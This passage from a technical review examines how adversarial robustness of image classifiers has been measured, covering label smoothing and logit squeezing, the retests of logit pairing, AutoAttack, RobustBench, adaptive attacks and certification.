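Under ordinary PGD, the smoothed network looked far more robust than the adversarially trained one. It even did better against 20 small steps than against 10 larger ones, which suggests that the attack got stuck when its steps were small. Auto-PGD, which is part of AutoAttack and adjusts its step size as it runs, exposed most of the weakness. The specially chosen starts come from output diversified initialization, which first moves the image to vary the logits. Running 20 steps of PGD from there succeeded on nearly every image.

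The last row also matters for the black-box claims, because images crafted on an ordinary network, with no knowledge of the target, fooled the smoothed network more than 90% of the time. In a similar test by Summers and Dinneen, the smoothed network kept 66.7% accuracy, but their transferred attacks were weaker, since even a second ordinary network kept 26.8%. Label smoothing is not a dependable black-box defense, whichever result is more typical.

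*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) offers one explanation for why PGD fails. An attacker can raise the margin loss by lowering the correct logit or by raising a wrong one. Smoothing trains the network to give all the wrong classes the same logit, which tends to flatten the gradients of those logits. The gradient of the correct logit then dominates the gradient of the loss, so PGD follows it even when only the gradient of a wrong logit would lead to a misclassification.

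For the first 20 steps, their attack follows only one of the two logits in the margin loss, switching between them on successive restarts. It then follows the whole margin loss for 80 more steps. A network trained with label smoothing and no adversarial training kept 10.9% accuracy under PGD and 0.0% under this attack. They also tested three published defenses that combined smoothed or altered labels with adversarial examples. Under PGD, these had between 61% and 73% accuracy, well above plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, all three fell below 37%, while plain adversarial training kept 44.5%.

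Noise and soft labels can give a network high accuracy under PGD that falls sharply under another attack. Naseer and colleagues demonstrated this with a method similar to Shafahi's, although theirs uses attacked images. They added heavy random noise to each training image, took one gradient step, clipped the result to the permitted range and trained on it with smoothed labels. Without smoothing, the network's accuracy under PGD was 0%, but it rose to about 75% as they increased the smoothing. They then attacked a Wide ResNet trained this way, using a second network whose gradients were not masked. The Wide ResNet's accuracy was 74.5% under 20-step PGD but 29.7% under this attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 1.6%.

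### Bounded logits

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, make the best theoretical case for small logits. Ordinary cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the correct class has a probability of exactly 1, which requires infinite differences between logits. A network approaching that minimum may have logits that change without limit between nearby images. Squeezing prevents this. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$, the best value for the correct logit is

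$$z_y=\frac{1-p_y}{\lambda}$$

which is always finite.

Finite logits are necessary for this kind of stability but do not guarantee it. Kanai's group showed this by passing the outputs of a network through a hyperbolic tangent before the softmax, which forces the logits to be small. Networks whose values before the tangent were large remained vulnerable. The group therefore designed a *bounded logit function* that peaks at a finite input and then declines slightly, so that pushing its inputs towards infinity does not lower the training loss.

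They tested it against squeezing and smoothing on CIFAR-10, at 8/255 and without Gaussian noise. These are the results for a ResNet-18:

| Method | Clean training: Square Attack | Clean training: targeted Auto-PGD | Adversarial training: Square Attack | Adversarial training: targeted Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.3% | 0.0% | 54.5% | 46.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 20.1% | 0.0% | 55.4% | 47.4% |
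| Label smoothing | 27.6% | 0.0% | 55.6% | 47.6% |
| Bounded logits | 31.7% | 0.0% | 53.8% | 46.2% |

Kanai and colleagues argue from the first column that small logits do more than obscure gradients, because Square Attack uses no gradients. The second column undercuts that argument, because targeted Auto-PGD found an adversarial example for essentially every image. Square Attack, limited to 5,000 queries, had failed to find the examples that existed for the 20% to 32% of images that survived it. The penalties made these networks harder to attack without gradients, which may have some practical value, but did not remove the adversarial examples.

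Squeezing did retain some benefit on MNIST at half the usual perturbation limit. With the larger of two networks, accuracy under the targeted attack was 39.8% with squeezing and 27.7% with no defense.

Squeezing and smoothing added about 1.5 points on top of adversarial training for the ResNet-18. For a Wide ResNet, the changes ranged from −0.6 to +0.4 points across the three methods. The group trained one network per setting and chose the best of five penalty strengths separately for each attack, without separate validation images. Picking the best of five could easily produce a gain of this size alone.

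Label smoothing had no clear benefit in this role either. Ma and colleagues found that it raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, but under their own attack, accuracy was 44.5% with smoothing and 44.7% without it. Naseer and colleagues saw much less masking when they combined smoothing with multi-step adversarial training, and reported a similar accuracy of 44.7%.

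None of the retests by Fu's, Ma's or Kanai's groups used Gaussian noise, so they don't directly test Shafahi's networks. The 40.9% robust accuracy for those networks remains an upper bound based on PGD alone. The attacks that cut smoothed networks' accuracy from 75% to almost zero differed from PGD mainly in where they started and how they chose their steps. Shafahi's group tried only more random starts and more steps.

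Researchers now use softened labels mostly within adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes several methods that take these labels from a second network or from averaged earlier predictions, partly to reduce overfitting to the training attacks. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds uniform smoothing inadequate for the hardest training images and proposes smoothing each label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

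## How robustness evaluation changed after 2018

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers turned their experience with broken defenses into guidelines, a standard set of attacks and a public leaderboard. ALP was one of many such defenses, but several of the papers behind these changes cite its retests, so its influence can be traced.

### What the guidelines took from ALP

Athalye and colleagues had set out the main principles in February 2018, a month before the ALP paper came out. They advised defenders to end their evaluation with an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the finished defense, and compared this to a final check on test data. They also advised running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them.

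A year later, Carlini and colleagues turned advice of this kind into a checklist. They cite seventeen works to show that most defenses had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely, including the ALP retests by the groups of Engstrom and Mosbach. They cite Engstrom's again in their advice on convergence, where they warn that an attack with very few steps can be adequate but takes much more thought and care. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. With perturbations limited to 8/255, attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one model had needed a million.

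Another item on the checklist is that defenders should release the model they evaluated, because a different one is "significantly less useful". The item doesn't cite ALP but fits it closely, since the Google group had released different models from those it evaluated. A connection is plausible because the checklist's nine authors included Kurakin and Goodfellow, who co-wrote the ALP paper, and Athalye, who co-wrote the first retest. But Athalye's group had another reason to want such a rule, because it had spent five times as long re-implementing the ICLR 2018 defenses as attacking them.

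Later papers cite the ALP retests for the same narrow point, that poorly chosen attack settings can make a model look robust. The retests also influenced later work through Hein and Andriushchenko, who co-wrote the one by Mosbach's group. Hein later co-wrote AutoAttack, now the standard set of attacks. Andriushchenko was the first author of Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack. Both also worked on the RobustBench leaderboard.

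The case still affects how researchers judge related methods. In 2024, Li and colleagues found gradient masking in TRADES and pointed to its similarity to logit pairing, which they described as abandoned because of gradient masking and unreliable robustness.

### AutoAttack, part by part

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) argued that guidelines were not enough, because even papers that tried to follow them overestimated robustness. They proposed AutoAttack, a test designed to leave the evaluator nothing to tune. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

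| Attack | Failure it guards against | Largest gap to the best of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | a badly chosen step size | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with a targeted ratio loss | a loss with vanishing or misleading gradients | under 12 points |
| FAB | a search that depends on one loss and one fixed limit | 59 points |
| Square Attack | masked gradients | 70 points |

The last column shows how badly each attack can fail when used alone. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but switching to the ratio loss reduced this to 0.0%.

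Auto-PGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, the full width of a pixel's permitted range, so that it can explore widely. In a 100-step run, it first checks progress after 22 steps and then at shorter and shorter intervals. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

The ratio loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. When a network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Simply enlarging the logits can cause this without changing any label. The *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) removes the effect of scale:

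$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{z_w-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. For logits of (4, 1, 0) with the first class correct, the DLR is −0.75, and dividing every logit by 10 does not change it.

Logit squeezing (LSQ) makes logits small, which avoids vanishing gradients, but cross-entropy is still a poor loss for attacking it. If ten classes have nearly equal logits, the cross-entropy gradient gives a weight of about 0.9 to lowering the correct logit and only 0.1 to raising each wrong one. The attack then tries to raise all nine wrong logits when raising one would be enough. This may partly explain why the smoothed network of Shafahi's group lost 13 points when the attack switched to the margin loss.

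AutoAttack runs a targeted version of the DLR loss nine times, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. The attack is still untargeted overall because success in any run counts. On one CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy to 35.9%, compared with 48.4% for the untargeted version with five restarts. On ImageNet, these nine classes are under 1% of the wrong ones, but they tend to be the easiest to reach, unlike the random and least likely classes that Kannan's group chose as targets.

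FAB looks for the smallest change to an input that alters its label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit. It follows the gradients of the logits rather than the loss, and Croce and Hein report that it can work on models with masked gradients. Square Attack uses no gradients. It was the strongest or joint strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. Its budget in AutoAttack is 5,000 queries, a quarter of what Andriushchenko's group allowed against the CLP and LSQ networks.

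Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. It measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. The exception was a network from Qin's group, who had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps. AutoAttack measured an accuracy 0.03 points higher than the group had reported.

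With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed PGD settings on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the networks where it did worse had masked gradients, and constant steps of $2\epsilon$ worked best on those. Mosbach's group had also needed large steps throughout on MNIST. Automatic step sizes can therefore work poorly against the kind of masking that clean logit pairing (CLP) and LSQ produce, which makes Square Attack an important part of the set.

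### RobustBench

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. They exclude networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, networks that make random choices while classifying, and networks that run an optimization loop for each image, because such designs often block standard attacks without adding much robustness. ALP, CLP and LSQ would all have been eligible, because each changes only the training and produces an ordinary classifier.

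The leaderboard has safeguards relevant to these methods. AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added this warning after one defense's accuracy fell from a reported 52.4% to 18.5% under AutoAttack, and to 7.4% when they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts. The MNIST network trained with CLP would probably have triggered the warning, since Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 6.1%, while a single run of well-tuned PGD reduced it only to 29.1%.

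The organizers also ask for the model and run the evaluation themselves. They may temporarily list a result without the model, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it later. ALP's 27.9% on ImageNet would have been listed this way.

The leaderboard lists only robust models, so readers can't see how far their ordinary accuracy falls below that of undefended networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds undefended networks for comparison and reports that recent robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy than early ones did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

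### Thirteen defenses and no new tools

By 2020 nearly every new defense paper included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether this had made evaluations reliable. They chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with published techniques. They concluded that the fault was "methodological rather than technical". Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

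One of the thirteen closely repeats the ALP story. It trains several networks together with an extra loss term that rewards differences between their predictions. It appeared in 2019, after both ALP retests, and its PGD tests used ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the loss that should mask gradients, so they expected ordinary attacks to work if run properly. They strengthened the attack in stages on CIFAR-10, at an $\epsilon$ of 0.01:

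| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| The different attack, repeated | 0% |

The largest drop in measured accuracy came from changing the step size. Ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ can move a pixel by at most $\epsilon$, half the width of its permitted range, so the original attack could not reach much of the region it was meant to search.

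Two oddities in the original results, both visible without running new experiments, had made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. The defense beat a leading adversarially trained model, and PGD often did worse than the same attack without a random start.

Another of the thirteen defenses replaced cross-entropy with a loss that pulls each image's features towards a fixed point for its class. The network's largest logit was near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%, which should not happen if the attack is working well. When Tramèr and colleagues instead moved the features directly towards the points of the wrong classes, accuracy fell below 0.5%. They advise studying the attack's loss whenever a defense changes the training loss.

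Their results also bear on claims that a new method improves adversarial training. They found that many networks trained with both a new method and adversarial training were less robust than those trained with adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

### Testing a defense that changes only the training loss

A defense like ALP is fairly easy to test, because the finished network has no random or non-differentiable parts to work around. The following procedure combines the advice in these papers with what went wrong for logit pairing:

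1. **Raise the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.** Plot accuracy against steps and keep doubling. Ten steps gave ALP its 27.9%, while up to 1,000 steps reduced a released ALP network to 0.6%.
2. **Search over step sizes, up to the full width of the permitted range.** Small steps stalled on the MNIST networks trained with CLP and LSQ.
3. **Add random restarts until they stop helping.** Carlini and colleagues mention ten as an effective number, but the MNIST network trained with LSQ still had 39% accuracy after one well-tuned run and 5% after 10,000.
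4. **Change the attack's loss and accept any wrong label.** Use a margin or ratio loss aimed at several likely classes in turn. Random targets alone made Xie's ImageNet networks look about 30 points more robust than they were.
5. **Run a query-based attack with a good record on masked networks.** A weak one gives false comfort, since SPSA left the MNIST network trained with CLP at 44.8%. If this attack succeeds where the gradient attacks failed, go back and improve them.
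6. **Tune the baseline without the new loss equally well.** Much of ALP's apparent gain on ImageNet came from comparing it with adversarial training at 3.9%, when others later reached 49.7%.
7. **Release the exact models behind the headline figure.** Nobody outside Google could attack the network that scored 27.9%, so its true robustness is still unknown.

The first three steps need to be combined at the end, which Shafahi's group did not do. The final score should use each image's worst result across all attacks.

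*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) uses some of the newer evaluation practices to test another defense that changes only the loss, by penalizing large gradients at clean images. It reports that accuracy levels off smoothly as PGD takes more steps and falls smoothly to 0% as the perturbation limit grows. It also reports results under AutoAttack, including attacks whose losses differ from the one the defense regularizes.

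Evaluators can test the attack as well as the defense. Carlini and colleagues suggest building a deliberately vulnerable model and checking that the attack succeeds against it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) develops this idea into a test of whether an evaluation is strong enough. If a ten-step attack fails on a network known to have adversarial examples, its failure on a new network is very weak evidence that the new network is robust.

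### The cost of thorough testing

One objection to stronger evaluation is the amount of computation it requires. On MNIST, the strongest attack by Mosbach's group computed two million gradients per image, which would be impractical for a large ImageNet network.

Most of the procedure takes much less compute than that. Running 1,000 steps on 1,000 images takes a million forward and backward passes, while one epoch of 10-step adversarial training on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 14 million. A group with enough compute to train such a network can therefore also run the check that exposed the released ALP model. Restarts take more compute, but the evaluator needs to repeat the attack only on the images it has not yet broken.

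Running more attacks may find few additional adversarial examples. For the gradient-penalty network, the larger version of AutoAttack took over five times as much computation as the standard one and raised the attacker's success by only 0.08%. Such a small gain is a good reason to use only the standard version on a network that shows no sign of gradient masking, but not on one that does.

### When a standard test becomes a target

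Tramèr and colleagues object to fixed sets of attacks because, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it and is still not robust. AutoAttack, one such set, had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they studied. On two of those four, it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. They conclude that nobody can automate the search for a defense's weak point.

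Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense. The dispute is about how people use it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, presents AutoAttack as a response to the checklist of Carlini and colleagues and runs it on 1,024 images per model. But the checklist asks for attacks adapted to each defense, and AutoAttack, as a fixed set of attacks, cannot provide those.

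Testing a defense with an attack adapted to it can change its leaderboard ranking. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table lists MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to a trained robust network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.78%, two points above the network ranked first. An attack adapted to the added operation lowered its accuracy to 42.25%, which puts it second. AutoAttack's automatic warning had not flagged the entry.

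The multi-resolution defense that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2024 failed much more severely. It had scored well under AutoAttack on both CIFAR datasets, but their adaptive attack cut its accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 14%.

Query-based attacks can fail in the same way. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) examines a defense that alters a network's output scores to misdirect such attacks. The defense's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5% when the attacker began alternating between lowering and raising the loss.

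There is some evidence, though, that high scores on the leaderboard usually reflect more than resistance to one test. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet models and found that those built to withstand AutoAttack also resisted the black-box attacks better. One of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87.4% of the time on an undefended network and 2.2% of the time on an adversarially trained one from 2020. However, the leading models mostly use adversarial training, whose robustness few people doubt, so the result is weaker evidence about a new kind of defense.

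Another response is to have a program choose and combine the attacks instead of relying on the same four, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) does. Language models may take this further. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured whether language models could break published defenses on their own. One agent broke 75% of exercise-style defenses but only 13% of real ones, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Language models have improved a great deal since those March 2025 results, so the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks looks weaker than it did in 2020.

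Researchers still have not settled on how to evaluate robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of nine sources, calls the state of reliable evaluation "Contested and evolving". It cites gradient masking in TRADES and inflated results for defenses that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it. Single trials and faulty gradients had made those defenses look more robust than they were. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also describes robustness evaluations as particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details.

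### Proofs instead of attacks

Certification can prove that a network is robust, which no finite number of failed attacks can do, and the proven bound is sometimes very close to the true robust accuracy. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests came with a proof that at least 93.32% of test images were safe. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures, which are 0.64 points apart.

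For larger networks, the two bounds on robustness are usually far apart. Computing robustness exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, and proofs that take less computation often give a figure far below the true one, especially if the network wasn't trained for certification. RobustBench leaves out certified bounds for this reason.

Randomized smoothing scales better. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common label, and guarantees that the label stays the same within a certain distance of the image. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this distance is typically smaller than changes people would not notice, and that the method takes substantial extra computation. Adversarial training has no such guarantee but does better in practice on large perturbations.

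A certificate also applies only to the images it was computed for. Carlini and colleagues point out that proving no adversarial example exists near any image in a test set does not guarantee the same for a new image.
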